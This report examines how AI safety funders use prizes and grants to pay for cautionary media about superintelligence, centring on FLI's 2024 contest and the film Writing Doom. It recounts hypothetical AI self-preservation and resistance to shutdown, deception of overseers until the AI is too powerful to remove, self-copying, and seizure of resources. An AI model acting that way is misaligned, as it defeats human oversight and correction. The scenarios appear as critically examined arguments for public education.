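# Prizes and grants for cautionary fiction and media about superintelligence

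## Why AI safety funders pay for stories, and how prizes differ from grants

Since 2019, organisations that fund AI safety work have also paid novelists, filmmakers, game designers and video makers to show the public how very capable AI could go wrong. They award prizes to the finished works that judges rank highest, and give grants before or during production on the basis of a proposal. The choice determines who bears the cost of work that fails and how early the funder can influence what audiences will hear.

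### The ideas behind the stories

Most of these works are about superintelligence. In the brief for its 2024 contest *Superintelligence Imagined*, the Future of Life Institute defined this as an AI system that outperforms the best human experts across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. It could be one powerful system or many weaker ones working together. Engineers might build it from scratch, or a less capable system might repeatedly improve its own design until it became superintelligent.

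Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. An existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes it in *Existential Risks*, is the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or drastically and permanently curtail its potential.

A chess example shows how misalignment, superintelligence and existential risk are related. Suppose a company trains a superintelligent system to win as many games of chess as it can. More computers would mean more wins, so the system has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. The system is misaligned because the company wanted a strong chess player and got something that competes with people for electricity and resists correction. An ordinary chess program with the same goal would be harmless because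 it couldn't stop people from switching it off, so the flaw becomes an existential risk only when the system is superintelligent.

Cautionary work is meant to explain this reasoning to people who have never met it, especially the point that a machine can be dangerous without malice, like the one in the example. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its brief that if people create agents more capable than themselves in every way, they should expect to "lose control by default". That claim is contested. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report 2026 treats loss of control as a hypothesised risk. Most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).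 The contest organisers included three sceptical essays on their reading list, as objections that entrants might want to answer.

### Why pay for stories at all

The AI safety movement's wealthy donors spent about a decade trying to persuade elite institutions that AI could be an existential risk, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and paid hundreds of millions of dollars to nonprofits and grantees for this work. People trained with this money found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. The donors did not target the general public, and public opinion reflects that. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

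Several people in AI safety concluded that the field had plenty of research but too few people to explain it. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research nonprofit Palisade Research, told a gathering of video makers in Berkeley that the field's technical vocabulary means nothing to outsiders. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, has moved from covering industry news towards narrative videos about how a superhuman AI might take over, because he thinks stories reach a more basic emotion. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* pays online creators for the same reason, and its organisers write that public awareness and understanding "remains limited".

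Paying an established creator buys reach. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It is less clear that the cause lacks reach. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, speaks of a "massive awareness gap", which implies that people worry little about extinction because they haven't heard the argument. But they may have heard it and found job losses more pressing. A ranking of people's worries can't show which explanation is right. Paying for stories does much more good, by the funders' own standards, if the first one is.

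### The funders

Three funders recur in the cases. One is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit active since 2014 that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and other technologies. Volunteers ran it at first, but it now has more than 20 full-time staff, mostly in policy, outreach and grantmaking, according to its *About us* page. FLI uses both prizes and grants. Besides running contests, it had funded 30 projects through the accelerator by April 2026. In May 2026 it announced $250,000 for its *AI Narrative Project* (2026), which is meant to engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

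The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists prioritize AI risk. From 2017 until its managers closed it in 2026, the fund made mostly small grants, often to individuals, for early-stage projects to reduce existential risk. Its managers spent some of that money on fiction and defended the decision in writing. Most of them had other jobs in the field and spent less than half their time on grantmaking. One of them explained in *Closing the LTFF* that the fund relied on this arrangement for its judgement.

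Manifund is a website where people post public proposals for charitable projects and donors choose which to support. It also gives budgets to "regrantors", people who know a field and choose which projects to fund. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). The site has directed a total of about $18 million to 520 projects. Its staff also run the Frame Fellowship in San Francisco, which trains and supports video creators who cover AI.

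### Who carries the cost and the risk

Economists call grants a "push" because they subsidise what goes into a project, and prizes a "pull" because they reward what comes out (Rietzke, *Push or Pull?*, 2015). With a prize, the funder pays only after seeing finished work. The maker pays for the work and risks that it turns out badly or that somebody else's is better. With a grant, the funder pays first and carries the risk that the novel is dull or never arrives. It has only a proposal and a track record to examine beforehand, so it must guess who is most capable. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that runs prizes, says one of their chief advantages is that the funder doesn't have to make this guess, because capable people select themselves, including people no grantmaker has heard of.

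Suppose a funder offers five prizes of $5,000 for short films, and a hundred people enter, each spending $500 worth of time and materials. The entrants spend $50,000 in total, $47,500 of it by the 95 who lose. The funder gets to choose from a hundred films for $25,000, half of what they cost to make. An entrant with an average chance of winning spends $500 for an expected return of $250 (5% of $5,000). Entering makes financial sense only for someone with a better than one-in-ten chance, so everyone else must want something besides the money, such as practice, publicity or a part in the cause.

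Suppose the same funder spends the $25,000 on grants instead. A hundred people each spend $50 worth of time on a proposal, and the funder covers the full $500 cost of 50 films. The 50 rejected applicants lose $2,500 in total, about a twentieth of what the losers lost in the contest. But if ten of the grantees never finish, the funder loses $5,000. And if the funder can't judge quality from proposals at all, the 50 funded films will include only two or three of the five best that the contest would have brought in.

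Real costs can be much higher than $500. Architectural Record described a firm of about a dozen people that spent about $25,000 to compete against 50 firms in a 2010 competition for a Winter Olympics building in Munich. The firm's head enters fewer competitions in lean years because, although he has the time, he has no income to live on while he works on them. A writer with a free summer is better placed. When the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced its contest on an effective altruism forum, the lead organiser recommended it to students on summer break. Prizes therefore give unknown makers a chance, but only if they can afford to lose.

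In *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011) model a contest as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the goods. The sponsor benefits only from the best entry, so the effort put into the others is wasted. Even so, they prove that a contest gets the sponsor at least half of what conventional procurement would under a large family of assumptions about how skill varies among entrants, and at least a quarter in the remaining cases. Story contests probably waste less than the model implies, because a funder that wants to spread an idea can gain from the tenth-best story as well as the best, and losing writers can still publish their work. FLI encouraged its 2024 entrants to do so after it announced the winners.

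Grants also leave losing applicants unpaid, so the argument that they are fairer than prizes depends on applications being short. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross, 2018) modelled the effort scientists put into proposals and found that it may be worth about as much as all the research the funding supports, especially when only a few can win. The example above assumed that each proposal took $50 worth of time. If each had taken $500 worth, the 50 rejected applicants would have lost $25,000, as much as the funder gave out.

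Asking for new work without pay also raises an ethical objection. The International Council of Design's *ICoD position on unpaid work* calls such competitions unethical if entrants get no compensation of any kind, but allows a contest that serves a deserving cause, has no commercial entity behind it, respects the makers' ownership of their work and produces something of demonstrable value. FLI's 2024 terms meet part of that test. The organiser was a nonprofit and entrants kept their intellectual property, though they granted FLI an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to host and share their work. But FLI accepted only work that was unpublished at the deadline, so entrants could not first earn their costs back elsewhere, and it offered no money for honourable mentions.

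There is little research on whether prizes or grants get better results. Rethink Priorities' literature review, *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, found no agreement among economists on when to prefer prizes, only a rule of thumb that they suit cases where the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. The review found only one study that established a causal effect of prizes with preset criteria on innovation, and that study counted patents in England in the 19th and early 20th centuries. In July 2026, Challenge Works still described the evidence as emerging.

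The usual argument for paying after the work is done is weaker for stories than for inventions, because judges can see that a film is gripping and accurate but cannot tell from the film whether it will change anybody's mind. Manifund has tried a form between prize and grant, in which investors pay for a project at the start and a charitable funder later buys their shares if the project succeeded. Its staff argue that recognising success afterwards is much easier than predicting it, and give penicillin as an example. That is true of penicillin, but a funder who waits until a short story about a runaway AI is finished knows more about the quality of the writing and hardly more about its effect on readers.

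### Where a funder can shape the message

Whether it offers a prize or a grant, a funder can shape a work's message when it writes the brief, chooses whom to pay, and helps with distribution.

Funders set the topic before creators start work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) required contest entrants in 2024 to help their audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?", which assumes that it might. Calls for grant proposals also steer creators toward particular topics. In September 2026, FLI told applicants to its accelerator that it was prioritizing three topics: the AI industry's "race-to-replace" and how to change course, harms and incidents from advanced systems, and the ways people could lose control of them. Some funders even set quotas. Frame required its fellows to devote 60% of their output over eight weeks to AI's effects on society,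 though that topic covers workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

A funder can choose whom to pay by stricter or looser standards than the brief sets. Contests publish the criteria by which judges score entries. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ranked effectiveness at conveying the risks of superintelligence first, ahead of scientific accuracy and ease of distribution, and warned that entries weak on it were very unlikely to succeed. Even a brilliant, accurate film would very likely have lost if it left viewers reassured. In a 2025 contest, entries had to engage with a particular essay, and FLI had the essay's author help judge them (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Grant decisions usually leave more to the taste of whoever holds the budget, and they can depend on considerations that have little to do with the work. The manager who wrote *Closing the LTFF* admitted to narrowing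 what the fund would consider to suit the legal and reputational limits of its parent charity. A grant, unlike a prize, also lets the funder step in while the work is under way. On some film projects tied to FLI's own campaigns, its staff "work closely" with the people they fund, according to the institute's *Grantmaking work*.

Distribution matters because few people read most stories unless someone promotes them. In 2024 FLI promised to show winners and honourable mentions on its website indefinitely and to promote them to its followers. It also barred all entrants from publishing their entries until it had announced the results, so it could choose which ones to publicise first. Grant funders often buy an audience along with the work by choosing creators who already have a following, but this gives them less control than a contest does. The YouTube presenter Hank Green made a sponsored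 episode of his science show with ControlAI. The episode drew 1.8 million views, but Green then told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

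## The 2024 Superintelligence Imagined contest

*Superintelligence Imagined* was open from 31 May to 31 August 2024 and drew more than 180 entries. The Future of Life Institute awarded six of them a total of $70,000 and listed seven others on its website as unpaid honourable mentions. It also published the brief, the judging criteria, biographies of the judges and some of their comments, so readers can compare the winning entries with what the institute asked for.

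### Rules and prizes

Entry was free and open to people of any age and country, as long as their work had an English version. They could use any medium, including physical installations, if they put the result online. FLI suggested that videos, animations and infographics might succeed, and said it would also love to see video games, graphic novels and fiction. Entrants could use AI if they disclosed how.

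FLI planned five prizes of $10,000 each. *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd, impressed FLI so much that the institute added a $20,000 grand prize for it and gave the five original prizes to other entries. FLI announced the results on 25 October 2024.

Entrants could not have counted on the extra $20,000 while making their entries. The $50,000 on offer averaged less than $280 per entry, and teams had to share what they won. Effct, a team of six, won $10,000 for a series of posters, or about $1,670 each if split equally. Seven Sardines, a team of seven in the Philippines, made a video game and received an honourable mention, which paid nothing.

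Several of the winners already had a career or an audience. Dr Waku runs a YouTube channel. Young Asian Scientists is a youth-led studio that makes science videos. The German winner, Karl von Wendt, publishes science fiction and children's books as Karl Olsberg, makes videos about AI risk, and posts about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong. A grantmaker in AI safety could easily have found von Wendt without a contest, whereas prizes are supposed to find talented people whom no grantmaker has heard of.

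It is hard to know how many of the works would exist without the contest. Dr Waku interviewed the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio for a winning video, and told FLI that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. If so, the contest made a difference, though the institute's name may have attracted Bengio more than the chance of $10,000 did. The anonymous maker of the *Lethal Intelligence Guide*, an animated film that got an honourable mention, acknowledged making part of it before the contest began. FLI's ban on published work did not exclude earlier unpublished drafts. None of the other makers discussed in their published summaries whether their work depended on the contest.

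### The argument in the brief

FLI introduced the contest's question about the threat from superintelligence by noting that large companies, including Meta and OpenAI, had recently reaffirmed that they meant to build AI more capable than humans across a range of domains. It warned that people should expect to lose control of such agents by default, which could end in disempowerment or extinction, and that this might happen soon.

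The weak point in FLI's brief is the step from capability to loss of control. FLI defined superintelligence purely by performance on cognitive tasks, but its warning was about agents, which pursue goals. A system that answers any scientific question better than any scientist, but does nothing until somebody asks, could meet the definition, yet the warning doesn't obviously apply to it. To connect the definition to the warning, an author has to explain why a very capable system would pursue goals of its own, or why people would hand it power and be unable to take it back. The brief relied instead on the authority of experts who had warned of a race to superintelligence, signed a statement on extinction or called for a pause. FLI left the explaining to the entrants, who did it in several different ways.

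FLI based its claim that superintelligence might come soon on a survey, telling entrants in 2024 that AI researchers saw a 10% chance of such a system by 2027. According to a note in the brief, the researchers had forecast "High-Level Machine Intelligence", a term FLI did not define there. Entrants who repeated the figure were trusting FLI's judgment that the two terms meant much the same thing.

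The Future of Life Institute also gave entrants a reading list of eleven items. Three were introductions, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and five made the case that superintelligence is dangerous. Of those five, FLI had produced two, and a third was a TED talk by its president, Max Tegmark. The three sceptical items were Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), and David Krueger's *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (2019). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) FLI had less to offer entrants who came to agree with the sceptical items than those who wanted to rebut them.

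The brief also covered more than extinction. FLI asked for the consequences for "our economy, society, and world", and many entrants wrote about surveillance or pollution.

### Criteria and judges

The judges scored entries on three criteria, of which FLI called the first the most important:

- **Effectiveness at conveying the risks of superintelligence.** FLI advised entrants to research their audience, test a prototype and use the feedback, much as an advertising agency would.
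- **Scientific accuracy and plausibility.** Entries had to fit the science of AI or describe something that could plausibly happen. FLI explained that an unrealistic portrayal was unlikely to motivate people to take the issue seriously.
- **Accessibility and portability.** FLI treated it as a bonus if a work could travel widely without losing its effect, and suggested e-books over printed books, websites that work on phones, and translations.

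Artistic quality was not a criterion. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told FAD Magazine at the launch that creative approaches and art were powerful tools for education, and the criteria also treat art as an educational tool. According to FLI, even accuracy matters because it helps to persuade.

In practice, the judges cared about artistic merit. Justin Liang, one of the nine judges, wrote that two entries had earned high marks for creativity. Either the judges had a creativity score that FLI did not publish, or Liang was counting creativity under one of the published criteria. Elsewhere in the brief, FLI had asked for "bold, ambitious, creative" work.

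The Future of Life Institute described its panel as leaders in the science and communication of AI risks. Communication was much better represented than science, with six of the nine members having worked in it, according to their biographies. Emily Schwartz had led media strategy for the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and Sofia Pires had worked on brand strategy at agencies including Ogilvy. Ben Cumming was FLI's communications director. Beatrice Erkers had held the same post at the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, and now ran its Existential Hope programme. Alexis Harrell and Elise Racine had done communications work and taught AI governance for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

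The remaining judges were Eddy Altmann, chief technology officer of a nonprofit that gives awards for creative work; Nell Watson, an adviser and author on AI ethics; and Liang, head of compliance for Google's hardware division. Aguirre, whom FAD Magazine had called a judge, was not on the final panel.

None of the judges' biographies mentions technical research on machine learning, or a career writing novels, directing films or designing games. Racine, who founded an activist art collective, came closest to being a practising artist. Such a panel is well placed to judge whether a general audience would follow an entry, but less so to check the science. Racine judged the Bengio interview to be scientifically accurate and noted in the same comment that an authoritative figure adds credibility. Relying on a speaker's authority is reasonable for a video with Bengio in it, but judges can't do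 the same for a short story by an unknown writer.

### The featured works

The table lists the featured entries other than *Writing Doom*. "Fiction" here means a story with characters, and "explainer" means a work that mainly sets out facts and arguments.

| Work | Makers | Form | Kind | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *6 Magazine Covers from the Future* | Effct | Posters, website | Mixed | $10,000 |
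| *How AI threatens humanity, with Yoshua Bengio* | Dr Waku | Video | Explainer | $10,000 |
| *Superintelligence: The End of Humanity or Our Golden Age?* | Zeaus Koh, Nainika Gupta (Young Asian Scientists) | Video | Explainer | $10,000 |
| *The Great Plan* | Karl von Wendt | Multimedia | Fiction | $10,000 |
| *ZARA MARS* | Marcus Eriksen, Vanessa Morrow, Alberto Hidalgo | Graphic novel | Fiction | $10,000 |
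| *A beginner's guide to Artificial Superintelligence* | Ramiro Castro | Video | Explainer | Honourable mention |
| *Beyond Control* | Michael Backlund, Alexandra Sfez | Short story | Fiction | Honourable mention |
| *Ctrl+Cmd* | Seven Sardines | Video game | Mixed | Honourable mention |
| *Lethal Intelligence Guide (Part 1)* | Anonymous | Video | Explainer | Honourable mention |
| *The Benefits and Dangers of Artificial Superintelligence* | Gavin C Raffloer, Aaron Reslink | Video | Explainer | Honourable mention |
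| *This Is Not A Game* | Jurgen Gravestein | Quiz game | Explainer | Honourable mention |
| *What Comes After the Human Era?* | Troy Bradley | Video | Explainer | Honourable mention |

The thirteen featured works, including *Writing Doom*, comprise four pieces of fiction, seven explainers and two that mix both. Fiction won three of the six prizes and $40,000 of the $70,000, but only one of the seven honourable mentions. The judges may have found stories more effective, but FLI has not said how many of the 180 entries were fiction, so it is unclear whether a story had a better chance than an explainer.

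Castro's *A beginner's guide* stays closest to the standard argument about misalignment. The footballer Messi stands in for a superintelligent AI that pursues a goal in conflict with human survival and could cause extinction without malice. This is the chess example applied to football. Castro ends with the milder message that AI should empower humanity, innovation deserves protection and the public should have a say.

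In von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, people give up control willingly. When the President announces the plan, the audience is ecstatic, but the people who have to carry it out wonder what all the new data centres are for and why nobody may ask. Von Wendt never reveals the plan's purpose, because the story is about people's inability to understand the decisions of a superintelligent AI, which they follow blindly because it promises good results. A common objection to stories about AI takeover is that a machine would need some way to seize power. This story avoids that objection because people do as the AI recommends. A different objection is that most patients take medicines they don't understand on the advice of somebody who knows more, and they are usually right to. The story works only if readers feel that the secrecy makes this case different.

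Dr Waku's half-hour video covers misalignment and loss of control, as well as misuse, in which the harmful goals come from people rather than the AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 in Review* (2024), Dr Waku concluded that these problems call for political as well as technical change, so the public has to get involved.

In *Beyond Control*, four scientists accidentally create an AI that advances rapidly towards superintelligence. They are torn between wonder and terror, and have less and less time to deal with the extreme opinions around them. Backlund and Sfez wrote the story for readers aged 16 to 25 and published it as an e-book in English and French, with footnotes. Two judges thought the scientists came across like children, which Erkers considered a good analogy for people playing with something they don't understand.

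*ZARA MARS* takes place in 2052, on a nine-month journey home from Mars. Captain Zara uses a "mindlink" to talk with Sarvajña, the ship's sentient superintelligent AI, about rogue AI, malicious people, the alignment of an AI's values and the possibility of a benevolent AI. The makers added a discussion guide for high school and college classes. The premise is an awkward fit for the contest's brief, because one of the two characters discussing the dangers of superintelligence is a superintelligence. Students who read the book might remember the AI's companionship better than what it says about extinction.

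Effct's six posters are covers of imaginary magazines from the future that show superintelligent AI emerging and threatening human existence. Each comes with a list of sources and a description that presents the argument behind the fiction, so viewers can check the reasoning after seeing the poster.

*Superintelligence* (Gravestein, 2024), a quiz that FLI featured as *This Is Not A Game*, has 18 questions in four missions called Myths, Risks, Hopes and Fears. The player has to "save humanity" by completing them all. A wrong answer brings up the words "You're dead!" and an offer to continue. Many of the questions teach vocabulary. In one, the player chooses whether instrumental convergence means that an AI becomes evil, learns to use tools, or seeks power as a means to an end. The last answer is correct, and it is why the chess system sought more computers. Another question covers deceptive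 alignment, which means that an AI appears safe when it is not.

The quiz format works well for definitions but less well for open questions. To survive one question, the player has to pick whether controlling superintelligent AI will be challenging, impossible or easy, although experts disagree. Gravestein devoted five of the 18 questions to hopes, and the sensible answers to these are modest. For example, superintelligence could optimise the distribution of renewable energy, while the other options are perpetual motion machines and an end to the need for energy. A player who finishes the game will have seen the main technical terms and some reasons for optimism, but little of the reasoning that connects them.

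The other explainers differ more in style than in content. Koh and Gupta use LEGO stop-motion and skits to show young viewers how people might reach superintelligence and what might follow. Raffloer and Reslink spend nine minutes on ways a superintelligent AI could replace, outmanoeuvre or manipulate people, and end with links to groups that work on alignment. Bradley places superintelligence in the long history of humanity, then imagines one possible future in detail. The *Lethal Intelligence Guide* is by far the longest, at an hour and twenty minutes, and its maker hopes to make existential risk a topic of dinner-time conversation in every household.

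### What the judges rewarded

The Future of Life Institute published 26 judges' comments, two on each featured work, and shortened some of them. The comments cover what the judges liked and disliked in entries they thought good, but not why more than 160 others failed.

Seven of the comments mention length or the time a work takes, and four of those are by Erkers. Altmann struggled to stay engaged throughout the *Lethal Intelligence Guide* and suggested splitting it up. Liang gave Bradley's 34-minute video a lower accessibility score because of its length and thought 10 to 15 minutes would have been enough, while Erkers suggested 7 to 12. Erkers praised the length of Raffloer and Reslink's nine-minute video, but still thought few people would sit through it. Length evidently counted against an entry, but a famous guest could make up for it. The Bengio interview ran about half an hour and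 still won $10,000, although Altmann thought a series of short videos would work much better.

The judges also liked works that covered many risks. Pires praised *The Great Plan* for touching on loss of control, surveillance, climate change, inequality and authoritarian government. Harrell praised the range of risks in *ZARA MARS*, and Racine thought Castro's video would have been better with a few more examples. This preference may have worked against the purpose of the contest. Surveillance and inequality don't require superintelligence, and many people already worry about them. Someone who finishes *The Great Plan* more worried about surveillance has learned little about superintelligence. Castro's video, with its single example, stays on the one idea that FLI said the public rarely hears.

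Judges also praised balance and hope, although no criterion mentioned them. Erkers loved that *Beyond Control* was "not all doomy" and had some hope in the end, and Liang called it a balanced debate about harms and benefits. Erkers also liked the video by Raffloer and Reslink for including both harms and benefits. She heads a programme called Existential Hope, which may explain her preference. Neither work won any money, while *The Great Plan*, which leaves its audience wondering, did. The comments show that hope did not count against an entry with these judges, but they are little evidence that it helped.

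Production quality mattered more than the criteria suggest. A judge who signed as Eleanor (probably Watson, since nobody named Eleanor was on the panel) credited the Young Asian Scientists video with reasonably high production values. The same judge thought the *Lethal Intelligence Guide* was not quite polished enough for a film, and wrote that the Raffloer and Reslink video could be compelling with more polish. This is defensible under the first criterion, because people stop watching videos that look amateurish, but it favours teams with money or equipment.

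Standards of accuracy varied with the medium. Harrell found the predictions in *ZARA MARS* relatively accurate and excused some sensationalism because readers expect it in a comic book. Racine accepted the exaggeration in the Messi story because the story reflected common discussions in AI safety research. Racine's reasoning comes close to treating a work as accurate when it agrees with what the field already believes.

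The sharpest criticism of accuracy concerned *Ctrl+Cmd*. The player is a technology leader who chooses which AI research to pursue, and must build up the company's AI while balancing its effects on society. Liang enjoyed the game and found it easy to use, but was confused by its scoring. Nearly all technological progress seemed to reduce the score for "benefit to humanity", and the link between particular projects and that score was ambiguous and sometimes faulty. Players learn from a game's rules, so this is a more serious flaw than a wrong fact in a video. If almost every project does harm, players learn to distrust progress in general and never find out which kinds of AI are dangerous, or why. FLI's president was arguing at the time for building AI tools that bring specific benefits while avoiding more general systems, a distinction that such scoring would hide. The judges still ranked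 the game among the best thirteen entries. A game in which progress almost always does harm fit FLI's brief, which asked only how superintelligence might threaten humanity.

### Who saw the entries

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the entries to reach people who were new to these ideas. The *FLI 2024 Annual Report* (2026) says the contest "engaged the broader public", but the contest page gives no view or visitor counts for any of the works, so outsiders can't use it to check that claim.

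The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the results in its newsletter on 1 November 2024, then featured the winners one at a time. Effct's covers appeared in *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI* on 2 December, Dr Waku's video at the end of that month, and the Young Asian Scientists video in *The AI 'Shadow of Evil'* on 31 January 2025. The best available figure for the winners' audience is the size of the newsletter's mailing list, which had more than 43,000 subscribers for each of these editions and more than 44,000 by the time FLI presented the final winner.

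Those numbers are an upper limit on the newsletter's reach, since only some subscribers open an email and fewer watch a half-hour video linked in it. If all 43,000 had watched one of the winners, it would have gained about a fortieth as many views as Hank Green's sponsored episode. The makers' own channels and FLI's social media accounts will have added viewers, but the contest page doesn't include a count.

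View counts would understate the audience for some entries. A teacher who downloads *ZARA MARS* once may use it with several classes, and a poster can reach people who never visit a website.

The makeup of the audience matters as much as its size. Most people who subscribe to the newsletter of a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI have heard of superintelligence. The same is probably true of people who found the *Lethal Intelligence Guide* through Liron Shapira. He recommended it in the notes to *Doom Debates*, a show whose stated mission is to raise awareness of imminent extinction from AI.

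## The winning film Writing Doom and its successor Seat at the Table

British filmmaker Suzy Shepherd made *Writing Doom* without knowing whether anyone would pay her for it. The film won the contest's $20,000 grand prize. She has since made a second film, *Seat at the Table*, with grant funding and has asked for money to develop a third.

Shepherd was already a professional when she entered. Her profile on the short-film website Shortverse, *Suzy Shepherd*, lists factual films for the University of Oxford, the World Health Organization, NHS England and the BBC, and a documentary that premiered at the BFI Flare festival in 2022. None of them concerns AI. A grantmaker in AI safety had less reason to know of her than of Karl von Wendt, who was already posting on the field's forums. She is therefore closer than he is to the talented outsider whom prizes are supposed to find.

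### A villain nobody can beat

*Writing Doom* is a 27-minute film, almost entirely conversation, set in the writers' room of a British television drama about spies, politics and future technology. The network's executives want the villain of season six to be an artificial superintelligence. Jerry, the head writer, thinks this is a terrible idea. Max, a newcomer, is studying for a PhD in machine learning and joined the room because viewers who liked his fan fiction signed a petition. The other characters are Gail, a technology consultant, and two more writers, Anders and Mimi.

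The setting gives the characters a practical reason to raise objections. A television villain must be dangerous enough to fill a season but weak enough to lose at the end, so when somebody complains that a machine can't want anything, they are pointing out a problem with the plot, and Max can explain an idea from AI safety without giving a lecture. The Future of Life Institute had suggested that entrants answer sceptics, and Shepherd built nearly the whole script out of such exchanges. She also avoided having to show a superintelligence on screen.

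### From a goal to a catastrophe

Max mostly takes for granted that a superintelligence could exist. He says that intelligence has no theoretical limit and that an AI might become superintelligent by improving its own code. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do, but the argument requires only that intelligence can exceed the human level.

The writers then object that a machine has no desires. The reply is that "want" is a useful shorthand. Biologists can say that genes "want" us to survive, even though genes have no minds, because genes affect the world in ways that help them spread. A chess program "wants" to win in the same limited sense.

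This partly explains why a capable AI would pursue goals, which the contest brief left unexplained. The comparison with genes makes it plausible that something can pursue a goal without being conscious, but it doesn't establish that a very capable AI would pursue one goal at the expense of everything else. Max half admits this. He tells the others that some of the field's best counterarguments are that people misunderstand how goals form in an AI, or what a utility function is (a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are). When somebody asks how goals form in current systems, he answers that researchers have basically no idea. The conversation moves on, although most of what follows depends on the AI pursuing a single goal in this way.

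Shepherd explains why a goal might do harm by adapting the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. Sofia Pires, one of the judges, praised Shepherd for changing the paperclips to chess, according to the Future of Life Institute. Max's example is Stockfish, a real chess program that no human can beat. He explains that Stockfish is too narrow to do anything wild, but a more general system could seize the world's computers and electricity to learn more chess, leaving hospitals without power and millions of people starving.

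One of the writers asks how much chess there can be to learn. Max replies that there are more board states than atoms in the universe. That is true of possible games but not of board states, since there are roughly 10^45 legal positions and about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. His point still holds, because 10^45 positions are far too many to work through.

A chess program is a better example for newcomers than a paperclip maximizer, because chess programs exist and most people know that they beat humans. But viewers may conclude that only silly goals are dangerous. Shepherd addresses this immediately by having a character object that a chess program is unlikely to behave that way. Max then substitutes the goal of curing cancer, which an AI might pursue by using every computer in the world to test drug compounds. An AI with a good goal can therefore compete with people for resources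 just as one with a silly goal can. However, Max assumes that the AI cares about nothing else. An AI that also cared whether patients died would not take the electricity that hospitals need.

The writers discuss whether its makers could give it that second concern, and suggest that anything so clever would know what people had meant. Gail answers that knowing what your makers meant is different from wanting it. For example, evolution gave people a desire for sex because sex leads to children. People understand this, yet they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

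The analogy is good because it describes something that happened. A process that selected for one result produced intelligent beings who want other things. But the analogy is incomplete. One of the writers jokes that they do want babies, as loads of people do, and this is a fair objection because evolution's "aim" has partly survived. AI developers, unlike evolution, can also look at what they have made and correct it.

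Max doubts that correction would work. He says developers train a machine learning system by rewarding some behaviour and penalising the rest, rather than by writing values into it. An AI with other aims would have a reason to behave well until it was too powerful to remove. He asks the others to imagine a five-year-old who inherits a multi-billion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. All the candidates are cleverer than the child, and the dishonest ones know they are being watched. The child may even prefer a dishonest one, because an honest adult wouldn't allow ice cream for dinner every night.

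The story warns that overseers may fail to spot a liar, and the ice cream adds a separate argument that their own approval favours the liar. The comparison is weakest in assuming that the candidates' intentions are already formed when they arrive at the interview, because training helps to form an AI's intentions and might produce an honest one. Max answers that nobody could be sure, and that people would have only one chance to get it right before AI was part of everything they do. He never defends the claim about one chance, and people would have many if AI systems failed in small, recoverable ways first.

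Gail's point is that a superintelligence could harm humanity without hating it. She compares humanity to an anthill in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric dam, though they have nothing against ants. She credits the image to Stephen Hawking.

### Why the writers can't switch it off

The obvious precaution is to keep the AI on an underground computer with no internet connection. Max compares the AI to Einstein held captive by Neanderthals: Einstein would eventually persuade one of them to let him out. A colleague reasonably objects that Max can't keep winning the argument by saying the AI is clever. Gail has a better answer, which relies on ordinary commercial motives instead of superhuman persuasion. She says nobody would lock the AI up in the first place, because people have to give AI important things to do to get real use out of it. Companies were already connecting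 models to the internet and letting them deploy code.

Jerry then proposes a game the writers use to find plots. One team plays humanity and the other plays the superintelligence, and he assigns people to the side they don't believe in.

Humanity first asks the AI to accept a different goal. The AI refuses, for the same reason Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people. Max adds that human hearing evolved for practical purposes and the love of music may be a side effect, but nobody would give up music because of that. Next, humanity tries to change the AI's code by force, but the AI has already copied itself onto a million hard drives. Finally, humanity tries to turn off the power, but the AI has hidden its intentions until this no longer works. Shutting down every grid on Earth would require everyone to cooperate against an enemy they can't see.

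During the game a writer objects that a machine has no survival instinct, as Zador and LeCun did in one of the sceptical essays on FLI's reading list. Max gives the usual reply, that a program can't win at chess while it is switched off. This is a strong answer for any AI that plans towards a distant goal, but it doesn't show that an AI would have such a goal.

When asked how the AI would kill everyone, Max says he doesn't know. He compares this to playing Stockfish, whose moves he can't predict even though he knows he will lose. That inference is safe in chess because both sides start with equal pieces and nothing outside the board affects the game. A strong amateur who began with an extra queen and two extra rooks would beat Stockfish. Winning takes resources as well as skill, and a new AI has only the resources people give it. Gail's remark about companies connecting AI to everything therefore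 supports Max's conclusion better than his own comparison does, because it explains how the AI would get those resources.

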